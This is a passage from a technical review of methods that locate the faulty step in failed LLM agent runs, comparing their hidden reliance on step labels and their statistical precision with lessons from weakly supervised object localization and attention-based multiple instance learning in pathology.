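All these methods assume that a faulty step leaves some trace in the model's internal calculations. To check how visible this trace is, Jin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the labelled step and the step before it, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. With averaged vectors from the last layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the similarity was 0.90 on the CaptainAgent runs and 0.77 on the Magentic-One runs.

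They also tested whether labelled steps from different runs are more similar to each other than to other steps. They measured this with the silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the two groups overlap completely. The values were −0.04 and 0.05.

SOAP's results don't contradict this. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and two steps of the same run share a topic, a format and much of their context, so a difference confined to a few directions barely affects the similarity. Without rescoring, SOAP found the labelled step in 39.15% of the CaptainAgent tests when it used its selected band of directions, and in 12.17% when it used all 20. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on which directions it uses.

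Jin and colleagues trained their tool, ReCast, on 1,496 failures with step labels and 1,044 successes. For 1,112 of the failures, the label is the step that at least two of three language models picked, and people decided the labels for the other 384. ReCast scored 45.43% on 124 CaptainAgent runs and 33.33% on 58 Magentic-One runs, slightly below the scores Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report for SOAP on their smaller test sets.

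### Probes and grafting, which need step labels

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also fit their tools on labelled steps. They wanted to know whether a language model holds more information about the faulty step than its answers contain.

Their first tool is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in a step's vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that labelled steps get high sums and all other steps get low ones. On a new run, the probe blames the step with the highest sum. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 47.62% of the CaptainAgent test runs, while the best of three prompting methods on the same model found it in 14.29%. On the Magentic-One test runs, the figures were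 28.57% and 7.14%.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but their evidence doesn't show that the model knows which step is faulty. Activations represent many features of the text, and the probe learns from the labels which of them go with a faulty step. The probe may therefore be using those features to identify the step itself, without the model ever having singled one out. Even with the half-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 36.51% accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs. Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe at each of two points in every layer and don't say how they chose the one behind each reported score. If they chose it by its test accuracy, the scores are too high.

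Their second tool, *grafting*, changes the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the components within a layer that each have their own set of attention weights:

1. On labelled training runs, find the step to which each head attends most when the model is about to answer. Keep up to five heads whose choice most often matches the label. These are the locator heads.
2. Find up to five heads that contribute most to the step number the model writes, whether or not it is right. These are the writer heads.
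3. On a new run, take the step that most of the locator heads favour, and alter the activations of the writer heads so that the model is more likely to write its number.

Only the first stage needs step labels, but that stage determines which step the graft promotes. Grafting raised Qwen 7B to 30.16% on the CaptainAgent runs and 10.71% on the Magentic-One runs, well below the probe's scores. With grafting, the smallest model scored higher, at 38.10% and 28.57% respectively.

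Stronger models do at least as well with ordinary prompting. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, scored 52.38% and 35.71% on the same runs, higher than every probe and graft.

### How precise the scores are

| Tool | Step labels used to fit it? | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | no, only to choose settings | 47.62% | 34.48% | 63 and 29 |
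| OAT, tested by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | no | 16.72% | 10.11% | 63 and 29 |
| OAT, tested by Jin and colleagues | no | 9.68% | 5.17% | 124 and 58 |
| ReCast | yes | 45.43% | 33.33% | 124 and 58 |
| Linear probe, Qwen 7B | yes | 47.62% | 28.57% | 63 and 28 |
| Grafting, Qwen 7B | yes | 30.16% | 10.71% | 63 and 28 |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than these tests can give. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the Magentic-One runs are all multiples of 3.57 points, which is what one transcript is worth in a test set of 28. An accuracy of 25% therefore means 7 correct answers. If the 28 runs are a random sample of such failures, the usual 95% margin of error is

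1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 28) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 41%. The formula is rough for so few runs, but Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a similar range of 13% to 43%. For the smallest model, grafting's apparent advantage over the probe on these runs, 28.57% against 25.00%, is a single transcript.

The finding that probes outperform prompting is better supported than any single score. The probe beat the best prompt for all seven models on both parts of Who&When, although the seven comparisons aren't independent because they use the same runs.

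SOAP's 34.48% is also uncertain because the sample is small. One split of 29 runs gives a margin of error of 17 points. Averaging three splits helps, but they all draw on the same 58 runs, and even a test on all 58 would leave a margin of 12 points. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.82 points, but this measures how much the score varied between splits, not how well these 58 runs represent other failures. SOAP's lead over OAT is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but the uncertainty could explain its lead over ReCast, which is about one point on the Magentic-One runs.

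Getting the margin of error down to 5 points at 25% accuracy would take about 290 test runs, five times as many as the Magentic-One part contains. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did one larger test, on more than a thousand mostly short runs from a collection called CORRECT-ERROR, and the tools' scores were much closer together. SOAP scored 61.78% and OAT 56.50%. Prompting Qwen3.5-9B to halve the run repeatedly until one step remained scored 59.92%.

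## Do methods said to need no location labels use them anyway?

SOAP computes its scores without step labels, but its developers used labelled runs to choose its settings. Researchers who locate objects in images did much the same for years while describing their methods as needing only image labels. A 2020 re-test gave every method the same number of location labels, and the progress reported over the previous few years largely disappeared.

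### From a classifier to a box

The method that started this line of work is *class activation mapping* (CAM), from 2016. It begins with a classifier trained only on image labels such as "duck". The classifier divides an image into a grid of N places and computes a set of features at each one. It then averages each feature over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight and adds up the results. If g_d(i) is feature d at place i, and w_d is that feature's weight for "duck", the image's duck score is

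h = Σ_d w_d · (1/N) Σ_i g_d(i)

Choe and colleagues note that the averaging and the weighting can change places without altering the result:

h = (1/N) Σ_i s(i), where s(i) = Σ_d w_d g_d(i)

The duck score for the whole image is therefore the average of the duck scores s(i) at each place, and these scores form the map.

Suppose an image has only four places, showing the duck's head, its body, the water and the sky, with scores of 9, 7, 1 and −1. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The method keeps every place at or above a threshold τ and draws the tightest box around the largest connected group. With τ at 0.5, the box contains the whole duck. At 0.2 it also includes the water, and at 0.9 it contains only the head. The same map can therefore give a good or bad box depending on τ, which the image labels don't supply.

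*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well a box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 10 by 10, a box of the same size shifted sideways by 3 has an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54. A 4 by 5 box around the head, inside the true box, has an IoU of 20/100, or 0.2. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

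Choe and colleagues use three measures built on these ideas:

- *MaxBoxAcc* is the share of test images with a correct box, at whichever single threshold τ makes that share highest.
- *MaxBoxAccV2* averages this share over three IoU requirements (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). It also considers the boxes around all connected groups instead of only the largest.
- *PxAP* applies when people have marked the object's exact pixels. At each threshold, precision is the share of kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

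The first two measures use whichever threshold scores best against the test boxes. Choe and colleagues choose it this way because a fixed threshold could favour some methods over others. Someone using a method on new images would have no boxes for choosing the threshold.

### How developers chose their settings

CAM's highest scores tend to fall on the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Five methods published between 2017 and 2019 were designed to spread the scores over the whole object. For example, Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring areas during training. Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object. An image counted as correct only if the method named the object and drew a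 box around it.

The new methods also brought new settings, such as how much of an image to erase. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports how the values were chosen. Hide-and-Seek's developers found their threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and SPG's developers ran a grid search. The papers on Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL compared settings on the test images themselves. Judging a setting by its boxes takes location labels in some form, even if someone only checks a few pictures by eye, because that person already knows where the objects are.

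Choe and colleagues argue that some location labels are unavoidable, because image labels alone may not determine where the object is. They propose that all developers use the same number of location labels and declare it, rather than stop using them.

### Six methods with equal labels

For each dataset, Choe and colleagues set up three groups of images that don't overlap. They trained on a large group with only image labels and chose settings using a small group with boxes or pixel masks (10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages). They used the test images only for the final score. They tried 30 random settings for each of the six methods, on each of the three datasets and with each of three networks, which took 1,620 training sessions. For each combination of method, dataset and network, they tested the setting that had done best on the small group.

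They published the results twice. The first version used the network from whichever point in training scored best on the labelled images. They later judged this inappropriate because localization accuracy fluctuates so much early in training that its peak is mostly noise. The extended version uses the network from the end of training and replaces MaxBoxAcc with the newer measures. The table below shows the extended version's results, with each later method given as a difference from CAM in percentage points. The last column gives the averages from the first version.

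| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average | Average, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Network trained on the labelled group | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 75.7 |

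No later method clearly beat CAM in either version, but the averages hide large variation. In the first version, Hide-and-Seek gained 4.9 points on CUB with one network and lost 4.4 with another, so a paper that reported only the first network would have appeared to show an advance.

Using location labels was only one cause of the earlier gains. Classifying the object correctly also improved a method's result on the old measure, and Hide-and-Seek and ACoL improve classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average. Methods that spread their scores also produce larger boxes at a fixed threshold, even when the score map is no better.

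With one network on CUB, Choe and colleagues' ADL reached 39.2% on the old measure, whereas its developers had reported 52.4%. This gap could be a reason to doubt that Choe and colleagues reproduced the later methods faithfully. They attribute it to their shorter training, which was the same for every method. But the shortfall seems to lie mainly in naming the species, since the same ADL model drew correct boxes for 75.6% of the birds and CAM for 71.1%. Elsewhere, ADL's boxes were worse than CAM's.

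The last row of the table may matter more than the comparison between methods. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network directly on the small labelled group, which every other method had used only to choose settings. This network beat CAM on all three datasets. In the extended version, its settings also had to be chosen using those same labels, and it still led by almost 8 points on average.

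The lead is 14 points on CUB, with 1,000 labelled photographs, and 3 points on ImageNet, with 10,000. CUB contains only birds, so the network can learn a bird's outline from every labelled photograph. Even so, a developer who has the boxes can waste most of their value by using them only to choose settings.

The choice of settings mattered for the weakly supervised methods. On CUB, two-thirds of the random settings did worse than a rule that always marks the centre of the image. CAM, which has the fewest settings, was among the methods least sensitive to them, and Choe and colleagues recommend it to anyone with no location labels.

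### Choosing a model without boxes

Researchers continued to use location labels to choose models after the practice was criticized. In *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that they use ImageNet's validation boxes only for evaluation. Yet they measured box accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and kept the version that scored best. In their experiments, localization was best early in training and classification was best late, so the choice of when to stop mattered.

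Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object to Choe and colleagues' solution as well. Someone who turns to weak supervision because boxes are expensive won't have 10,000 images with boxes for choosing settings. They propose generating substitute boxes automatically and choosing the model that agrees with those. They compared three sources:

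- *Selective Search* merges neighbouring areas of similar appearance and involves no training.
- *CLIP* is a model trained on images paired with text. Given the class name, it produces a map that can be cut into a box.
- A *region proposal network* (RPN) is trained on boxes that people drew in other datasets, without the class names.

Selective Search and the RPN propose several boxes per image, so a classifier trained on the image labels picks one. The table shows plain CAM's MaxBoxAcc on the test images for each kind of information used to choose the model.

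| Basis for choosing the model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 29.37% | 46.83% |
| True boxes | 70.40% | 64.06% |
| RPN boxes | 70.40% | 63.60% |
| CLIP boxes | 69.76% | 64.01% |
| Selective Search boxes | 61.20% | 63.60% |

On the bird dataset, CUB, choosing the model by classification accuracy lowers localization by 41 points, and choosing with substitute boxes from the RPN recovers all 41. The size of that drop is uncertain, though. The table lists the 29.37% among results whose thresholds come from the test boxes, but elsewhere Murtaza and colleagues describe models chosen by classification accuracy as using an automatic threshold computed from each map. If the 29.37% also used that threshold, some of the drop comes from the threshold, not the choice of model. Their training curves show that the choice does contribute, because localization peaks within the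 first few passes through the data and has already declined by the time classification is at its best.

Setting the threshold requires better boxes than choosing the model does. When the substitute boxes were also used to set the threshold, CAM's accuracy on the birds stayed at 68.93% with the RPN but fell to 22.79% with Selective Search. Rough boxes can still be good enough to rank a good model above a bad one, but a threshold fitted to boxes of the wrong size will reproduce that size. Ranking can also fail, as it did for ADL, where Selective Search led to a model that scored 32.08% and true boxes led to one that scored 75.83%.

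The RPN still relies on location labels, but they come from another dataset. MS-COCO, which is commonly used to train such networks, includes thousands of labelled birds. The case for calling CLIP free of boxes is stronger, and CLIP did almost as well here.

Murtaza and colleagues found that some later methods did improve on CAM under a fairer test. With settings chosen on true validation boxes, TS-CAM (2021) and SAT (2023) scored 89.52% and 91.33% on CUB, compared with 70.40% for CAM. Both use a newer kind of network, which may account for part of the gain. On ImageNet, the improvement was 2.7 points for TS-CAM and 6.1 for SAT. However, SAT's score on CUB also drops to 70.24% when settings are chosen by classification accuracy.

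Murtaza and colleagues still call model selection without location labels an open issue, and later work supports this. The same group's next method, *TeD-Loc* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025), derives its classification from its localization so that a single model can do both. They choose that model by its localization performance, which again requires bounding boxes of some kind.

Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, come closer to doing without location labels. They detect small drones in thermal video, using labels that indicate only whether a frame contains a drone. They also use those labels to choose which version of the model to keep. To set the threshold, they record the highest score in each frame with no drone and take the 95th percentile of those scores. This needs no location labels because any high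 score in an empty frame is a false alarm, wherever it falls.

Yet the choice of which classifier layer to use did depend on boxes. In preliminary tests, Son and colleagues compared two layers using the true drone positions. The earlier layer located drones better and the later one classified frames better, so choosing by frame labels alone would have led to the wrong layer. Their paper includes a table of the labels used at each stage, which makes this kind of dependence much easier to find.

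### Where step labels enter SOAP

The same kind of table can be made for SOAP. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 30% for building the reference, 20% for choosing settings and 50% for testing.

| Stage | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs | Step labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the reference directions | 38 | 17 | no |
| Choose the layer and the band of directions | 25 | 12 | yes |
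| Choose the attention layers, strength and window | the same 25 | the same 12 | yes |
| Score the steps of a new run | – | – | no |
| Measure accuracy | 63 | 29 | yes |

The *window* is the number of earlier steps to which a step can pass its score. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues disclose all of this, and they are right that SOAP needs no step labels for training. But a developer using SOAP as they did has to label some runs first. At the 27 minutes per failure that Zhang and colleagues' annotators needed, labelling 37 runs would take about 17 hours, which is manageable.

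SOAP searches many settings for so few labels. Its first stage tries every band of neighbouring directions among the first 20, which makes 210 bands for each layer. DeepSeek-8B, an open model, has 32 layers, so there are more than 6,700 combinations of band and layer. The second stage tries 4 groups of attention layers, 7 strengths and 6 windows, or 168 combinations. Each stage keeps the combination that most often identifies the labelled step.

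With 25 labelled runs, the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 useless settings each had an independent 12% chance of naming the right step in any run, about the rate for random guessing on the CaptainAgent runs. The best of them would probably get at least 9 of the 25 right, or 36%, and then fall back to 12% on new runs. Image researchers had less of this problem. Choe and colleagues had at least 1,000 labelled images per dataset, and the settings ranked in nearly the same order on those images as on the test images.

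SOAP's reported accuracy comes from separate test runs, so this sort of luck can't explain it. Some test runs may still have influenced the choice of settings. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues average over three random splits but report a single chosen configuration for each dataset and model. If they chose it using the labelled runs of all three splits together, roughly a third of the test runs in any one split were also used to choose the settings, because they were among the labelled runs of another split.

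An experiment in the appendix bears on how much of SOAP's accuracy comes from the labelled runs and how much from the unlabelled failures that give the method its rationale. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the directions computed from failed runs with random ones, which contain no information about agents, and then used step labels to choose the settings again.

| Directions | Qwen3.5-9B, CaptainAgent | Qwen3.5-9B, Magentic-One | DeepSeek-8B, CaptainAgent | DeepSeek-8B, Magentic-One |
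|---|---|---|---|---|
| From failed runs | 47.62% | 34.48% | 45.50% | 28.74% |
| Random | 33.33% | 25.29% | 36.51% | 27.59% |

With random directions, SOAP kept at least 70% of its accuracy in every column. In the last column, using the failed runs added one correct answer in 87 tests. A step's vector tends to extend further along random directions when it is longer, so SOAP may be exploiting a link between vector length and errors. In another test with Qwen3.5-9B, random directions scored only 13.23% and 9.20%, but that version had no rescoring and kept the layer chosen for the original directions. Rescoring and choosing new settings together raised the scores to 33.33% and 25.29%, although the experiments don't separate their effects. The failed runs improve accuracy, most clearly on the CaptainAgent runs, but much of SOAP's accuracy doesn't depend on them.

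Other experiments depend on step labels less obviously. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues conclude that a handful of unlabelled runs is enough, because SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B still scored 43.39% on the CaptainAgent runs when only 12 unlabelled runs supplied the reference. But they also used the 25 labelled runs to choose the settings afresh. Their tests of transfer between datasets also used labelled runs to choose the settings. With DeepSeek-8B, a reference from the Magentic-One runs gave 39.68% on the CaptainAgent runs, but the settings came from labelled CaptainAgent runs. These transfer tests used half of the target dataset as the labelled portion, which is more than usual.

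This matters because the best settings differ between datasets. With Qwen3.5-9B, a window of one step works best on the CaptainAgent runs of Who&When. On the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant, the same window gives 15.94%, below the 21.01% SOAP gets without rescoring. A developer with a new agent and no labelled runs would have to guess which settings to use.

### A fair comparison with equal labels

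Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned SOAP on labelled runs from the dataset being tested, but ran OAT and the prompting methods with the settings recommended in those methods' own papers. OAT might not gain much from such tuning, but it scored 16.72% on the CaptainAgent runs without any, and SOAP has no equivalent untuned score.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran the agent version of Choe and colleagues' most telling comparison. They trained a linear probe directly on the labelled runs used to choose SOAP's settings. The probe is a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers in a step's vector. To choose its layer and how strongly to restrain its weights, they repeatedly left out one labelled run, trained on the others and checked the prediction for the run left out.

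| Method | CaptainAgent, Who&When | Magentic-One, Who&When | CaptainAgent, TraceElephant | Magentic-One, TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.92% | 20.69% | 18.60% | 17.39% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.62% | 34.48% | 35.66% | 23.19% |
| Probe, DeepSeek-8B | 35.45% | 19.54% | 20.93% | 20.29% |
| SOAP, DeepSeek-8B | 45.50% | 28.74% | 42.64% | 30.43% |

This result is the opposite of the one for images. SOAP won all eight comparisons, so a small set of step labels helped more when used to choose SOAP's settings than when used to train this probe. The narrowest win was 3.70 points, or 7 more correct answers in 189 tests, but several others were far too large to dismiss.

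The probe had very little data from which to learn its 4,096 weights, though. The 25 labelled CaptainAgent runs contain about 220 steps, of which 25 are faulty, and the 12 Magentic-One runs contain only 12 faulty steps. Besides its labels, SOAP had the advantage of unlabelled reference runs and of rescoring, which passes blame back to earlier steps. Without rescoring, SOAP scored 39.15% with Qwen3.5-9B on the CaptainAgent runs of Who&When, below the probe's 43.92%, but it still beat the probe on the other three datasets. An obvious next test is to apply the same rescoring to the probe's scores.

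A probe trained on more labels may also match SOAP. Zheng and colleagues' linear probe, which used a different model and was trained on up to 63 labelled runs, matched SOAP's score on the CaptainAgent runs but scored about 6 points lower on the Magentic-One runs.

A fair comparison would give every method the same labelled runs and let its developers use them however they liked, whether for training, choosing settings or prompt examples. The probe could use the 20 reference directions instead of all 4,096 numbers, so that it would have far fewer weights to learn. Each method should also get a similar number of attempts at choosing its settings, since a method that tries thousands of combinations has more chances to find a good one. Repeating the comparison with 5, 10, 25 and 50 labelled runs, as Choe and colleagues did with different numbers of boxes per class, would show how many runs training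 needs to outperform tuning.

The comparison also needs a version that uses no step labels from the agent under test. The simplest option is to choose SOAP's layer, band, attention layers, strength and window on one dataset and apply them unchanged to another. A second is to draw the settings at random many times and report the full spread of scores, as Choe and colleagues did with 30 trials. A third is to have a language model name a step in each run as a substitute label, then use the settings with which SOAP most often picks the same step. However, if that model tends to blame the visible error message instead of its cause, the chosen settings may well do the same, just as thresholds fitted to Selective Search's boxes gave boxes of the wrong size.

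## Does a model that predicts the outcome well also find the cause?

Choosing an image model by its classification accuracy can lead to poor localization, so a developer with no step labels may be wrong to keep whichever scorer predicts failures best. The re-test by Choe and colleagues shows a similar mismatch between methods. With one network on the bird photographs, CAM classified the species correctly in 50.1% of test images. Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and SPG all exceeded 71%, but their localization scores were lower than CAM's by 4.2, 10.0 and 7.5 points of PxAP. With another network, SPG's classification accuracy was 21 points lower than CAM's, but its localization score was 3.1 points higher. Choe and colleagues chose the settings for localization, so these classifiers may not be at their best, but better classification clearly doesn't guarantee better localization.

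### When the background predicts better than the object

Choe and colleagues also prove when image labels can't be enough. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that we know, for every kind of patch, the exact probability that a patch of that kind comes from a duck photograph. We score each patch by this probability and keep those at or above a threshold τ. Some τ separates duck from background perfectly if and only if

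P(duck photo | object patch) ≥ P(duck photo | background patch)

for every pair of an object patch and a background patch. Some invented counts show what happens when one pair breaks the condition:

| Patch | In duck photos | In other photos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Water | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Webbed feet | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Sky | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |

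A threshold of 0.60 or lower keeps both the feet and the water, while a higher one loses the feet. A better classifier can't help, because these scores are already exact.

Webbed feet score lower than water here because geese and gulls have them too. If only ducks had webbed feet, every patch showing them would come from a duck photograph and score 1, and no patch of water could score higher, however much water the photographs contained. So Choe and colleagues' explanation, that duck photographs contain more water than feet, isn't enough.

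The proposed remedy, which needs no boxes, is to add photographs of lakes without ducks. The 5,000 extra water patches lower the water's score to 4,000/10,000, or 0.40, so a threshold of 0.55 separates duck from background.

They conclude that when the condition fails, no weakly supervised method can locate the object correctly, but they prove this only for methods that score each patch by this probability alone. A method that uses outside information, such as the link CLIP has learned between the word "duck" and the bird, might still succeed.

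### Why a symptom can predict better than the mistake

Suppose the airline agent enters a wrong booking number in 50 runs. In 20 of them, it corrects the number before calling the tool, and the run succeeds. In the other 30, the tool returns an error message, and 27 of these runs fail. No other run contains an error message or fails. The probability of failure is then 27/50, or 0.54, after a wrong number and 27/30, or 0.90, after an error message. A scorer with the exact value of both probabilities will blame the error message.

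This is more than an unlucky choice of numbers. Let a stand for the wrong number, e for the error message and y for failure. Suppose the wrong number matters only through the error message, so that once we know whether the message appeared, the number tells us nothing more about the outcome. Then

P(y | a) = P(e | a) · P(y | e) + P(no e | a) · P(y | no e)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54. The right-hand side is a weighted average of two probabilities, so it can't exceed the larger one, which is P(y | e). A symptom that lies between the mistake and the failure therefore predicts the failure at least as well as the mistake does. The symptom has this advantage in agent runs because of the order of events, whereas in photographs the background is a better predictor than part of the object only in some collections.

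The equivalent of the empty lake is a successful run with a harmless error message. Suppose 60 more runs contain the same message because the server was briefly down, and in each the agent tries again and succeeds. The message's score then falls to 27/90, or 0.30, and the wrong number scores highest. This only works if the messages look alike. If one reads "booking not found" and the other "server busy", a scorer can tell them apart, and the first still scores 0.90.

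CAM's tendency to mark only the most distinctive part of an object is the opposite fault. Choe and colleagues suspect that the bird dataset encourages this because every photograph contains a bird, so a classifier needs only the parts that distinguish one species from another. Similarly, when several errors contribute to an agent's failure, a scorer can predict the failure from one of them and miss the others. It might detect an irreversible booking but not the misread date that led to it.

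### From instance scores to a bag prediction

Multiple instance learning tries to build the relation between parts and label into the model. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is. The most direct model gives each instance a probability pᵢ of being positive and takes the highest, which is *max pooling*:

Ŷ = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

To predict every bag correctly, this model must give low scores to all instances in negative bags and a high score to at least one instance in each positive bag. If a positive bag contains three positive instances, the model only needs to find one. The high score can even go to a negative instance, as long as nothing like it appears in the negative bags. A model with perfect bag accuracy can therefore still have poor instance accuracy.

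*Attention pooling*, introduced by Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, mixes the instances before classifying them. Each instance has a feature vector zᵢ. A small network ω gives it a weight, the weights sum to 1, and a classifier ψ judges the weighted average:

aᵢ = exp(ω(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ω(zⱼ))

Ŷ = ψ(Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ)

Ilse and colleagues wrote that the weights "can be used to create a reliable heatmap", and many researchers have used them in this way. But a weight describes how much of an instance enters the mixture, and says nothing about which way the instance pushes the prediction. Suppose each step of a failed run has a single feature, where positive values are evidence of failure, and the model predicts failure if the weighted sum is above zero:

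| Step | Feature zᵢ | Weight aᵢ | Contribution aᵢzᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking number | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Tool reply | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Friendly closing message | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The sum is 0.5, so the model correctly predicts failure. Its attention is highest on the closing message, which was evidence against that prediction.

### Models that learn from what is missing

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models respect the standard assumption at all. They call their method an *algorithmic unit test*, after the small tests programmers write to check one property of a program. It uses artificial data with two signals:

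1. Every bag contains background instances, each a list of 16 random numbers centred on zero.
2. Positive bags also contain one to four signal instances, whose numbers are either more spread out or shifted upward. These are mildly hard to detect.
3. In training, every negative bag also contains a decoy instance with values near −10, which is very easy to detect.
4. In the test data, the decoy appears in the positive bags instead.

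The rules "positive if a signal is present" and "positive if the decoy is absent" both fit the training data perfectly. The standard assumption, that a bag is positive because of something it contains, permits only the first. Moving the decoy doesn't affect a model that learned the first rule, but it makes a model that learned the second get every test bag wrong.

Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. Four of the networks, including attention pooling and a transformer model called TransMIL, scored an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test. A fifth, based on Hopfield networks, never learned the training data. mi-Net, which uses max pooling, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for each instance, both passed the test with an AUC of 1.000.

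Raff and Holt stress that passing the first test proves little. SIL, an older method that deliberately ignores the assumption, scored 0.998 on it. In a second test, a bag is positive only if two different signals both occur. mi-Net failed this test, with an AUC of 0.999 in training and 0.000 afterwards, while attention pooling passed it perfectly. All of these tests score predictions for bags, so even a model that passes may point to the wrong instance.

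Agent runs contain many decoys. If most successful runs end with a booking confirmation, a model can predict failure from the absence of one, which isn't located at any step of the failed run. An attribution method will still score some step highest. It is less clear here than in the artificial data whether the model has learned the wrong rule, since an agent that never makes the booking does fail because something is missing.

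### Attention heatmaps in pathology

Researchers have had the most practice with these problems on pathology slides. The slides are so large that software cuts each one into thousands of patches, often more than 10,000. The label, such as the presence of cancer, usually applies to the whole slide. Researchers overlay the model's attention weights on the tissue and check whether the high weights fall on the tumour.

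*DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared heatmaps on five slides and found strong highlights in slides that contained no cancer. This is almost inevitable because the map rescales each patch's weight a to (a − min)/(max − min), where the minimum and maximum come from the same slide. The patch with the largest weight therefore always scores 1, even in healthy tissue. Likewise, a tool that blames the highest-scoring step in every run will blame a step even when none is at fault.

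Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, replaced instance labels with *evidence scores*, which can be positive or negative and can depend on the other instances. They estimate these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network. If unit i contributed an amount qᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, it receives

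rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) · rⱼ

For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The total is still 2, and evidence against the prediction stays negative.

One slide came from a head and neck tumour that a model had wrongly classified as free of human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP map showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a higher density of immune cells at the border, a known but not universal sign of HPV infection. The attention map showed neither the reason for the wrong prediction nor the difference between the two regions.

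*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger comparison by the same group, tested six ways of making heatmaps on ten datasets, with three kinds of multiple instance model. The group removed patches in order of their scores and measured how the predictions changed. In almost all cases, attention heatmaps failed to reflect what the model used. The group's own method, LRP, did consistently well, but so did Single, a much simpler method that runs the model on one patch at a time. The group had earlier criticized Single for ignoring interactions between patches. The result on attention is more credible because a competing method did as well as the group's own.

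These results concern faithfulness. If a model diagnoses cancer from a staining artefact, a faithful heatmap highlights the artefact. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) therefore recommends testing the faithfulness of LRP maps by perturbation and separately measuring their overlap with regions that experts have marked.

Accuracy also doesn't show which heatmap to trust, because two models can predict about equally well while their attention weights differ in how well they identify the patches behind a prediction. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) added causal supervision to the training of an attention model. On four cancer benchmarks, the new model predicted about as well as strong existing ones. But in examples where the researchers removed the patches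 with the most attention, its confidence fell further than the ordinary attention model's.

With expert annotations, researchers can directly check whether a model finds the right location. *Beyond accuracy* (2024) compared networks on annotated pathology datasets and found that one of the simplest designs was the most reliable. That design scores each patch separately and averages the scores. Averaging doesn't follow the standard assumption that a single cancerous patch makes the whole slide positive, since one patch among thousands barely changes the mean. So a design that fits the assumption isn't necessarily the best at locating the cancer.

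### Where agent runs break the assumptions

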